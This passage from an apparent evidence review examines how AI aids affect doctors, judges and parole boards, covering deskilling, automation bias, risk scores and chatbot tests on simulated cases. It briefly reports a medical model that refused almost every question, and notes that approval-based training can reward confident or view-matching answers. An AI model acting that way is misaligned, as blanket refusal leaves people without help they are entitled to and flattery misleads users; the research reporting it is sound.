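Perhaps the doctors had come to rely on the marks and looked less carefully without them. But this was an observational study, and the two periods differed in other ways. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those done with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The records don't include how long the doctors spent looking, so the researchers couldn't check whether the doctors were hurrying. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the fall, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

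Chance may have contributed too. The centre with the highest rate at the start (39.7 percent) had the largest drop, and unusually high figures tend to fall on their own. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

The most puzzling figure is the detection rate with the software switched on, 25.3 percent, which was lower than the doctors' rate before they had any software. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that unaided doctors in earlier trials may have performed badly because they were used to AI, making the software look better than it was. Alternatively, the patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas.

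In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
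| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after they lost the software were 0.93 times the odds before, with a range from 0.76 to 1.12. This makes a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate (0.69) unlikely, but does not rule out a smaller one.

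Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss of attention may be temporary. The Norwegian study was not randomised either, and its inexperienced doctors had more than a year's extra practice by the last phase, which could hide a loss.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is easier to study than loss of skill, because researchers can plant the errors themselves. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

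| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got most of these images wrong. The gap overstates the harm of bad advice, because good advice had probably raised the figures in the middle column. The radiologists also knew that their mistakes would not harm patients. The program's error rate, 12 in 40, was far above that of products in use. It isn't obvious which way this biases the result, since people may trust a program more if it is rarely wrong.

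Radiologists can also be misled when AI fails to flag a cancer. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British screening radiologists read 60 mammograms with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. In MASAI, the equivalent danger was that a mammogram showing cancer would get a low score and be read by only one radiologist, who had been told that the risk was low. Hernström and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the scores, hoping they would look harder at high-risk images and raise fewer false alarms on the rest. The interval cancer rate includes any cancers missed as a result, so MASAI is reassuring about the net effect.

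It is unclear how well training protects doctors from wrong AI advice. In another trial in Sánchez's review, 44 doctors with 20 hours of training in AI worked through six written cases with advice from a chatbot. The researchers put serious errors into the advice on three cases for half of the doctors, and those doctors reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained doctors, so the training may still have helped. The problem may not be specific to machines, because the same wrong advice misled doctors about equally whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

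### Why a doctor with a model can do worse than the model alone

Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors difficult written cases and let half of them use GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

A doctor advised by a model can do better than the doctor alone but worse than the model alone. Suppose that in 100 cases the model is right 90 times and the doctor 75 times. Both are right in 70 cases, only the model is right in 20, only the doctor is right in 5, and both are wrong in 5. If the doctor follows the model in a random half of the 25 cases where only one of them is right, the doctor ends up right in about 82 or 83 cases overall. To beat the model, the doctor must pick the right side in more than 20 of those 25 cases,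 which requires recognizing when the model is wrong.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave radiologists AI predictions for chest X-rays and found that this did not uniformly improve their diagnoses. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own impression. When the AI agreed with them, they treated this as independent confirmation, although both had looked at the same image and could make the same mistake. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can unlearn these habits, a hospital should usually give a case to either the radiologist or the AI, not both.

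This may still be compatible with the experiments on automation bias, in which radiologists trusted the AI too much, because someone who can't tell good advice from bad may well follow some of the bad and ignore some of the good. Sánchez suggests that AI helped in mammography but not with the written cases because its advice was easier to check in mammography. A radiologist can look at a marked spot in seconds, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this directly, but it fits the MASAI trial, in which radiologists overruled most of the program's strongest warnings.

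### Chatbots assisting clinicians

Sánchez's search, which ran until August 2026, found only one randomised test of whether chatbots improve open-ended diagnosis, the GPT-4 trial. One person selected the studies, so the search may have missed others. Goh and colleagues ran a second trial, published in 2025, on what to do for a patient once the diagnosis is fairly clear. The 92 doctors in it scored about 6.5 percentage points higher with GPT-4, which was about as well as the model did alone, but they took roughly two minutes longer per case.

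Written cases leave out interruptions, queues and patients who forget to mention things. Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied real visits at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Penda and OpenAI had built a tool that checks a clinician's notes and decisions during the visit and warns of possible mistakes. The clinician decides first, which avoids the difficulty of a doctor starting from the machine's answer. The tool interrupts only if it detects a serious problem.

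The researchers compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, some to clinicians who had the tool and some to clinicians who did not. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and judged that clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. Penda had to encourage its staff before they made full use of the warnings. The reviewers relied on written notes, and the tool also prompted clinicians to write better notes, so some of the measured improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. OpenAI's involvement in the research is another reason to want an independent replication.

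When Penda later asked patients how they were, about 4 percent in each group said they were not feeling better, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does. Fewer errors could therefore help a few patients a great deal without noticeably changing the average.

### Fewer errors and better health

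Most of these studies show the same gap between better decisions and better health. Sánchez describes the colonoscopy and stroke trials in the table.

| Study | Effect on clinicians' work | Effect on patients' health |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI | 29% more cancers found, 44% fewer readings | No clear difference in interval cancers; deaths not measured |
| Colonoscopy trial, 685 patients | Detection rate of 54.8% with AI, 40.4% without | Cancers and deaths not measured |
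| Stroke alerts, four US centres | Treatment about 11 minutes sooner | Too few patients to measure recovery |
| Penda Health | 16% fewer diagnostic errors | No clear difference in recovery |
| GPT-4 on written diagnostic cases | No clear improvement | No patients involved |

Earlier stroke treatment should bring some benefit, because patients lose brain tissue while they wait. In colonoscopy, the link between higher detection and patient benefit is weaker, because the extra adenomas found are mostly small. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* covers 17,604 examinations, in which doctors using AI found adenomas slightly more often (29.5 percent against 27.3) but found advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, no more often (5.6 percent against 5.7). In the Polish study too, the number of advanced adenomas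 per examination hardly changed when the detection rate fell. A hospital that judged either the software or the doctors by the detection rate alone could misjudge how much cancer they prevent.

### What a trial would catch, and what it would miss

A randomised trial is a good way to catch a model that predicts accurately but does harm. In the radiotherapy example, the AUC rose while more patients died, and comparison with a control group treated as before would have revealed the extra deaths. A trial would also show that an alarm nurses ignore doesn't help patients, since they would do equally well without it. A trial could have caught the pneumonia model's mistake about asthma, but only after the hospital had sent some patients with asthma home. Researchers should therefore look for such faults in stored data first.

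A trial can easily miss harm to a small group. If the AI in MASAI had doubled the interval cancer rate in a group making up 5 percent of the women, there would have been about five extra interval cancers, too few to notice among 82 even if the researchers had recorded who belonged to the group.

A trial can also have the same flaw as the model if it measures the wrong outcome. The programme that selected patients by predicted cost would probably have passed a trial that measured its chosen patients' share of the hospital's spending. A trial's result also applies to the version tested. MASAI used Transpara 1.7.0, so a hospital that installs a later version is assuming that it is at least as good.

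Loss of skill is harder still to detect, because the same doctors often treat both groups. MASAI's radiologists read with AI in some sessions and without it in others. If using AI makes radiologists worse at reading without it, the control group's results were worse than they would have been in a hospital with no AI, and the trial overstated the benefit. Subtracting the counts in Lång and colleagues' first report from the final ones gives a rough check. In the last quarter of the women, radiologists found about 7.2 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 4.6 without, compared with 6.1 and 5.1 in the earlier women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to use the AI and trusting it more. The drop in the control group could be due to chance, since the later figure is based on only 59 cancers. To find out whether skill had declined, researchers would need to compare these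 radiologists with colleagues at hospitals that had never used the software.

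## Trials and natural experiments in courts and parole boards

Laqueur and Copus estimated what New York's parole board could have achieved with a formula, but the board never used it. Other researchers have compared similar cases that courts or boards decided with and without a score. Most of these studies are about bail or sentencing, and only one discussed here is about a parole board. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, Dyevre (2026) concludes that such tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

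### Forecasts that came too late in Pennsylvania

After people on parole shot dead two police officers in 2008, Pennsylvania looked for better ways to identify dangerous prisoners. Researchers built the parole board a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. It forecast a violent arrest, a nonviolent arrest or no arrest for each prisoner, and rated the forecast's reliability. Berk, who had also worked on the forecasts, evaluated the results in *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (2016).

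Staff introduced the forecasts between July and December 2012, and some were not ready in time for the prisoner's hearing. The delays seemed to have little to do with the prisoners, so the hearings with and without forecasts were nearly as comparable as the two groups in a randomised trial. One large difference was that 54 percent of the prisoners with a forecast were serving time for a violent offence, compared with 34 percent of those without, because staff had prepared the violent cases first. Berk therefore reported results for violent and nonviolent offenders separately.

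At first parole hearings, the board released 62 percent of prisoners when it had no forecast and 58 percent when it had one. The table shows the percentage released among prisoners whose forecasts had the highest reliability grade.

| Forecast | Nonviolent offence, forecast late | Nonviolent offence, forecast seen | Violent offence, forecast late | Violent offence, forecast seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
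| No arrest | 70 | 73 | 58 | 60 |
| Nonviolent arrest | 51 | 52 | 47 | 45 |
| Violent arrest | 54 | 39 | 40 | 41 |

Even without the forecasts, the board released a larger share of the people with favourable forecasts. Its files already contained much of the same information, including an LSI-R score. The biggest change in the table was for people in prison for a nonviolent offence who were forecast to be arrested for a violent one. In these cases the board could learn from the forecast of a risk it didn't already suspect. But Berk doesn't report how many people were in each group, and concludes that the overall pattern of releases did not change.

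To test whether the forecasts might still have changed individual decisions, Berk trained a second model to imitate the board's decisions when it had forecasts, then applied it to 5,153 prisoners whose forecasts had come too late. The model predicted refusal for 17 percent of the people the board had released, and release for 48 percent of those the board had refused. This is weak evidence that the forecasts changed decisions. The reversals add up to about 29 percent of the cases, and models of this kind matched the board's real decisions only about 70 percent of the time, so their ordinary errors could explain nearly all of the reversals. The model also predicted that, with forecasts, the board would have released about 70 percent of these prisoners, well above the 58 percent it actually released when it had forecasts.

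In the second part of the study, Berk compared arrests among 10,381 people released before or after the forecasts became routine, looking for a sudden change beyond any steady trend. The odds of a violent arrest under supervision fell by 34 percent and the odds of a nonviolent arrest by 19 percent. Given the odds just before the change, the share of parolees arrested fell from about 3.3 to 2.3 percent for violent crimes and from about 31 to 27 percent for nonviolent crimes.

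The forecasts alone seem unlikely to explain the drop in arrests. Suppose 100 prisoners apply and the board releases 62, of whom the police arrest 21 (34 percent). If the board had refused four of those 21, the police would have arrested 17 of the remaining 58 (29 percent). That is about the size of the measured drop, but no forecast is good enough to pick people that accurately. The board could also have released safer prisoners in place of riskier ones, but the release rates show little sign that it did so on the scale needed.

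Any other change in late 2012, such as new board members or a different style of supervision, would have affected the figures in the same way. Berk knew of no such change but accepts that one may have inflated the estimates. The result also depends on assuming that arrests otherwise followed a straight-line trend. With curved trends, the estimates were similar but too imprecise to rule out chance. The 2017 journal version concludes that the forecasts can improve parole decisions, but the study better supports the more modest conclusion that they did not make the public less safe.

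### Virginia's sentencing score

Virginia abolished parole in 1994 and began requiring prisoners to serve at least 85 percent of their sentences. To free up space, it aimed to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, and commissioned a score to choose them. Since July 2002, courts across the state have used the score for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences. Its developers fitted it to predict new felony convictions within three years, and it adds up points for age, sex, employment, criminal record and other factors. If the total is low enough, the front page of the judge's worksheet has a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment".

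In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared otherwise very similar defendants just above and just below the cut-off for recommending an alternative to incarceration. Those who narrowly missed the recommendation were 6 percentage points more likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 percent longer. The recommendation clearly influenced judges, but they followed it in only 44 percent of the cases where they received it.

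The researchers then compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after courts began using the score. Overall, courts sent just as many nonviolent offenders to jail or prison as before, and for just as long. Judges had apparently treated a missing tick as a reason to be harsher, so longer sentences for people with high scores offset the shorter ones for people with low scores.

This reshuffling should have reduced crime if the score gave judges new information about risk. But in the main analysis, the rate of new felony convictions within three years rose by about one percentage point, and most other measures of reoffending showed no clear change. The study may understate the effect of scoring everyone eligible, because only about 70 percent of the people who seemed eligible had a score. Most cases end in guilty pleas, so prosecutors helped set many of the sentences that the study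 attributes to judges.

A separate score for sex offenders had the opposite of its intended effect. It could only raise the recommended maximum sentence, yet after its introduction people convicted of rape were 5 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 24 percent shorter. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score makes leniency safer for them, because they can cite the score if the person commits another crime.

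### Young defendants and racial gaps

Age explains part of the disappointing result for nonviolent offenders. Being under 30 adds 13 points to the Virginia score, while five or more earlier incarcerations add only nine. Judges were nonetheless 6 to 7 percentage points less likely to send defendants under 23 to jail or prison than older defendants with the same score. Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the score.

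| Change in the chance of incarceration | As judges used the score | If judges had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Under 23, relative to older defendants | Up 4 points | Up 15 points |
| Black defendants, relative to white | No clear change | Up 3.7 points, but not in every version |

Courts have long treated young people as less to blame for their crimes. A judge who keeps a 20-year-old with a high risk score out of prison may agree with the prediction and still think prison is the wrong punishment. Someone who compared the judge's decisions with later convictions would count the decision as a mistake in predicting risk.

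The data showed no clear statewide change in racial gaps, but could not rule out a 12 percent increase in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. Among the half of judges who responded most to the score, Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17 percent relative to white defendants'. Black defendants had higher scores on average, but judges were also more lenient towards white defendants with the same high score.

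Judges appeared to rely on the score less over time. One judge interviewed by Garrett and Monahan explained not being interested in it by saying, "I also don't go to psychics." The score was also a weak predictor of reoffending, and even a model that Stevenson and Doleac built themselves explained less than 3 percent of the variation. In the journal version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strictly following the score would have reduced incarceration overall but led to harsher sentences for young people.

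### A randomised trial of bail hearings

In a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers randomly chose half of the county's first hearings after arrest. In those hearings, the court commissioner and the lawyers received a recommendation and scores from the Public Safety Assessment, the pretrial tool built from 1.5 million cases. The commissioner could release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or demand cash bail. PBS Wisconsin describes a hearing for a man with three pending misdemeanour cases. The commissioner called it "a close call" and followed the recommendation to release him without cash bail.

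*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reported the final results. Commissioners' decisions moved moderately towards the recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45 percent got a signature bond when the commissioner saw the score, compared with 58 percent when the commissioner didn't. But 28 percent of people in the group with scores were accused of a new crime before their case ended, compared with 27 percent in the other group. The researchers found no significant difference in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial gaps either.

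They offer two tentative explanations. One is that the score predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only a little more often than people with low ones. The other is that cash bail changes the behaviour of only about 5 percent of the people arrested. If so, even an excellent score could have prevented little crime, though it could still have spared people unnecessary bail.

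The county began providing the score in every eligible case without waiting for these results. It made the change in January 2020, according to *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019).

### Comparing the judge, the judge with the score, and the score alone

Equal crime rates don't show whether the score improved individual decisions. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) developed a method to test this and applied it to 1,891 early cases from the trial. They count a decision as wrong if the judge (their term for the decision-maker) demands bail from someone who would not have committed a crime if released without it, or releases someone without bail who then commits a crime.

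Nobody knows what people required to post bail would have done if released without it, a problem called selective labels. Random assignment gets around this problem. Suppose each randomly assigned group has 1,000 people, and judges release 750 in each without bail.

| | Judge alone | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, then arrested | 180 | 170 |
| Released, not arrested | 570 | 580 |
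| Faced bail, behaviour without it unknown | 250 | 250 |

Both groups should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released without bail. In this example, judges with the score released ten more of these people, so they demanded unnecessary bail from ten fewer. They also released ten fewer people who were then arrested. The score therefore prevented 20 mistakes per 1,000 cases, though the total number of mistakes is unknown.

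The score did not significantly change the judge's error rate in the real data. The 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues gives the percentage of cases in which the judge and the score agreed. The researchers worked out afterwards what the tool would have recommended for the group without scores.

| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Both for release without bail | 54.1 | 57.3 |
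| Both for cash bail | 15.8 | 18.2 |
| Only the score for bail | 20.7 | 17.1 |
| Only the judge for bail | 9.4 | 7.4 |

Agreement rose from about 70 to 75.5 percent, but the judge demanded bail in about 25 percent of cases with or without the score. In Dane County, as in Virginia, the score therefore affected who received the harsher decision more than how many people did.

Researchers can compare the score's errors with the judge's even though the trial had no group whose cases were decided by the score alone. Where the score and the judge agree, they are right or wrong together, so those cases don't affect the comparison. Where only the score recommended bail, the judge released the person without it, so the outcome is known. Where only the judge chose bail, the outcome without bail is unknown, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst possible results for those cases.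 Even in the best case, the score would have imposed unnecessary bail significantly more often than the judge did. They found the judge preferable to the score if an unnecessary bail demand is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. At lower ratios, the data don't show which is preferable.

This comparison puts the score at a disadvantage that is easy to miss. The tool recommended bail in about 36 percent of cases and the judge imposed it in 25 percent, so the tool was almost bound to recommend bail unnecessarily more often. The 36 percent figure resulted from the county's rules for turning scores into recommendations. With a higher threshold, the same scores might have matched the judge. The researchers also tried Llama 3, an openly available language model from 2024, on the same facts, and its recommendations were also harsher than the judge's decisions.

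According to Ben-Michael and colleagues, the best policy would be to show the judge the score only for people with the violence flag and high scores on the other two scales. That would prevent about one mistake in every 100 cases.

### Kentucky and Mecklenburg County

In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score in bail decisions and to presume that low-risk and moderate-risk defendants would be released without paying bail. Megan Stevenson examined more than a million of the state's criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and much of the change faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. In a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) argue that the effects of risk tools depend crucially on how judges use them.

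Albright, an economist who also studied Kentucky, found that recommendations can influence judges by changing their incentives as well as by informing them about risk. A judge who follows official advice to release someone is presumably less likely to be blamed. But judges did not follow the lenient recommendations equally often, and the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores grew. This can happen even if each judge treats everyone alike. For example, if judges in mostly white counties follow the advice and judges elsewhere ignore it, white defendants receive most of the leniency.

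MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* reports that Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, released more defendants after it adopted the assessment in 2014, with no increase in missed court dates or new charges. The county also changed other pretrial policies and had already been using a different risk score, so the improvement can't be credited to the new score alone.

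### Why the simulated gains did not appear

These results fall far short of what a well-known simulation predicted. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues used records of bail decisions in New York City to estimate what would happen if an algorithm's ranking determined who stayed in jail. As Stevenson and Doleac report, the simulation suggested that crime, which for most of the analysis meant failing to appear in court, could fall by up to 24 percent without any increase in the jail population.

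The simulation assumed that courts would follow the ranking, but in every study above a person could ignore the score and often did. That need not be a problem if people have good reasons for departing from the score. In a 2023 working paper, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who override an algorithm's recommendations. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than if they had chosen cases at random. The remaining 10 percent did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of information it lacked and reacted less to striking details.

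In Dane County, by contrast, the score did worse than the judge. The two findings concern different algorithms, and Dane County's tool recommended bail much more often than the judge imposed it, so the findings conflict less than they seem to. Still, they make it risky to assume that either judges or scores are generally better.

Judges also have aims other than preventing crime. Part of the gain that any such simulation predicts comes from detaining young people whom judges have chosen to spare. Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier research therefore overestimated how often judges misjudge risk, and they expect judges to be similarly reluctant to jail young people when deciding bail. The simulation could correctly predict how many crimes the ranking would prevent and still overstate what judges would be willing to do.

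In interviews that Sino Esthappan published in 2024, judges described using pretrial scores selectively, including to justify decisions they already favoured. Virginia judges similarly saw a low score as protection. Such uses make court records hard to interpret, since a judge who cites a score may not have been influenced by it. In Dane County, the judge's decision matched the tool's recommendation in 70 percent of the cases where the judge never saw it.

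### How far the court evidence applies to parole

Probably only some of these reasons apply to parole boards. Cash bail has a weak effect on behaviour, but refusing parole keeps a person in prison, where they can't commit crimes outside. Better predictions could therefore prevent more crime in parole than in bail. However, a board is less likely to learn anything new from a score, because it already has years of records. Berk gave this as the main reason releases in Pennsylvania changed so little.

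The same conflict of aims should arise in parole wherever the law lets a board consider the seriousness of the original crime, as it does in New York. Parole boards may want protection from blame even more than judges do, since Pennsylvania commissioned its forecasts after killings by people its board had released. A low score might make a nervous board more willing to release someone, just as low scores seem to have made Virginia's judges more lenient in rape cases. But a high score could make release almost impossible to defend, whatever else is in the file.

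A parole board could test this by withholding the forecast from a randomly chosen half of its hearings, much as happened by accident in Pennsylvania. It could then use the method that Ben-Michael and colleagues used in Dane County to find out whether the forecast reduced its mistakes, without having to release anyone it considered dangerous.

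## Tests of general chatbots on simulated cases

A sepsis alarm or a parole score predicts one outcome, so researchers can check it against records of that outcome. General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not predict one set outcome, so researchers mostly test them on written cases for which doctors or courts have already supplied an answer. This puts no patient at risk, but whoever wrote the case has already decided which facts to mention.

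### How a chatbot differs from a risk score

To build a chatbot, developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, then train it to give answers that people like. In a common version of the second stage, people compare pairs of answers, another model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the developers adjust the chatbot so that this model scores its answers highly. Human approval is then a proxy label for good advice. People may approve of an answer because it is correct, but also because it sounds confident or matches their views.

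The output is also harder to score, because a chatbot may name four diseases, suggest a blood test and tell the patient not to worry in a single paragraph. Two competent graders could disagree about whether that answer was right.

Patients also use chatbots with no nurse or doctor to check the answers. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which one in six American adults said they consulted a chatbot about health at least once a month.

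### An 80 percent failure rate

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models received each case in stages, first the symptoms and later the examination findings and laboratory results. Along the way they answered questions about possible diagnoses, tests, the final diagnosis and treatment.

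The models did worst at listing the possible diagnoses (the differential diagnosis), with failure rates that often exceeded 80 percent. Once they had all the information, every model named the correct final diagnosis more than 90 percent of the time, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*.

The 80 percent figure is easy to misread because the scoring was strict. The questions asked for all the answers that applied, and a response counted as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one. Leaving out one plausible disease therefore counted the same as listing nonsense. If a question offers ten possible diagnoses and a model judges each one correctly 85 percent of the time, with independent mistakes, it gets all ten right only about 20 percent of the time and fails about 80 percent of the time.

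Rao and colleagues also report accuracy scores, which ranged from 81 to 90 percent overall and so evidently give partial credit. By that measure, the models were about 21 points worse at listing possible diagnoses than at naming the final one. The weakness is real, but much smaller than it appears from the failure rates.

The researchers switched off web search and any optional reasoning setting, so the models could probably have done better with these on. They also didn't give the questions to doctors, many of whom might not have reproduced the manual's lists exactly.

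### Models against doctors

Models often beat doctors when researchers compare them on written cases. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues published the best-known comparison in *Science* in April 2026. They gave emergency-room records of 76 patients to two doctors and to o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World E.R. Patients* reports that the model's diagnosis was right or nearly right 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 and 55 percent for the doctors. Its lead over the better doctor was about nine patients. But it also beat a much larger group of doctors in other parts of the study, which used published case reports and invented cases, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026).

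*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* calls comparisons of this kind scientifically invalid. Doctors normally see and question the patient, and a test that gives them only another clinician's text makes them compete on the AI's "home turf". That is a good reason not to conclude that a model could replace an emergency doctor. The result is still meaningful, because doctors rely on colleagues' notes when they take over a patient, and the model interpreted such notes better than the doctors did.

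Buckley described o1-preview as "kind of like ancient history". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also replaced their models from the *JAMA Network Open* study, the newest of which were GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Newer models have also compared well with doctors. In September 2026, *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* reported results for about 150 primary-care cases. The study focuses on a medical system called Doctorina but includes general models.

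| | Choice of tests (0 to 100) | First treatment (0 to 100) | Poor or very poor verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus (Anthropic) | 90.3 | 86.6 | 4.7% |
| Doctorina | 89.4 | 83.7 | 5.3% |
| GPT (OpenAI) | 80.5 | 73.2 | 6.7% |
| Gemini (Google) | 72.1 | 62.9 | 14.0% |
| Physicians | 66.9 | 61.2 | 20.7% |

Chatbots may outscore clinicians on simulated cases partly because they write longer answers. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, models outscored Kenyan clinicians on most measures, and the clinicians often left out critical information. But the models also wrote much longer answers, which gave them more chances to mention what the graders were looking for. A busy clinician may leave out a step because it seems too obvious to write down.

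*Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* reports that ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered every matching question correctly on an examination in prenatal diagnosis. On questions based on a patient's case, the best model scored as much as 25 percentage points below the chief physician who took the same examination.

### When the model has to ask

In most of these tests, the model receives the facts without having to request them. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) required 32 models to request the facts. They wrote 20 difficult blood cancer cases, each with three rounds, from the first appointment to long-term treatment. In each round, a model could request one piece of information at a time before giving a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

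Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 68.1 percent overall. All 32 models were weakest at weighing alternative diagnoses, a finding that agrees with the *JAMA Network Open* result and does not depend on an all-or-nothing scoring rule. The models also stopped gathering information too early. They obtained about 57 percent of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26 percent in the last, when the genetic results that determine treatment became available.

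Models that obtained more information were more accurate (a correlation of 0.69). Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the main limitation is a failure to seek information, not a lack of medical knowledge. The correlation can't establish that, because medical knowledge also helps a model request the right information. Retesting every model with the complete file would separate the two explanations.

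The models' scores also fell from round to round, but mostly because the questions got harder. "Acute myeloid leukaemia" was a correct answer early on, but later it received only partial credit if the model didn't add the genetic subtype. Newer models tended to do better, so the strongest models at the end of 2026 would probably beat 68 percent. The results include no scores for doctors on the same cases.

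### Members of the public with a chatbot

A patient who asks a chatbot about a headache may not know which symptoms to mention. Bean and colleagues tested how well chatbots help people assess an illness in a study of 1,298 UK adults. Each participant read a description of someone who falls ill at home, named possible causes, and chose one of five responses, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website.

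When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right response in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right response in less than 44.2 percent. They were no better than the control group at choosing a response and worse at naming conditions.

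The transcripts show that information was lost both when participants described the case and when they chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69 percent of conversations, compared with 95 percent when they had the full description. In 16 of 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important facts, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Participants also left about half of the correct suggestions out of their answers. The models offered 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, of which only 34 percent were correct, and participants were barely better than chance at picking the right ones.

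Some of the models' mistakes were dangerous. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap between the models and their users. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one correct condition, and participants listed only 1.3 conditions on average, so a model that listed more had more chances to be right. The scoring can't explain why people with a chatbot did worse than people without one.

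Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, and their results did not predict which cases real people would find hard. A developer who tested only on simulated patients would therefore have missed most of the problem.

The data are from autumn 2024, and a newer chatbot might ask better questions. The users' knowledge probably matters too. Medical students know which findings to report and can tell when a suggestion doesn't fit. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a chatbot ranked the correct diagnosis first in 77.5 percent of cases, against 32.4 percent for those without.

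### Repeating false advice

A chatbot can also receive a complete record that contains a mistake. In a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, Omar and colleagues tested whether models would detect such mistakes. They inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge notes. In one note, for example, they added advice to drink cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed gullet. They also used 300 invented cases and health myths from Reddit, and asked the models to identify any false medical information.

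Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that 20 models given a neutral prompt accepted false advice 46.1 percent of the time when it appeared in a discharge note, but only 8.9 percent of the time when it appeared in a Reddit post. GPT-4o accepted 10.6 percent of all the false statements, while some small models accepted more than 60 percent. MediPhi, a medical model, accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost every question.

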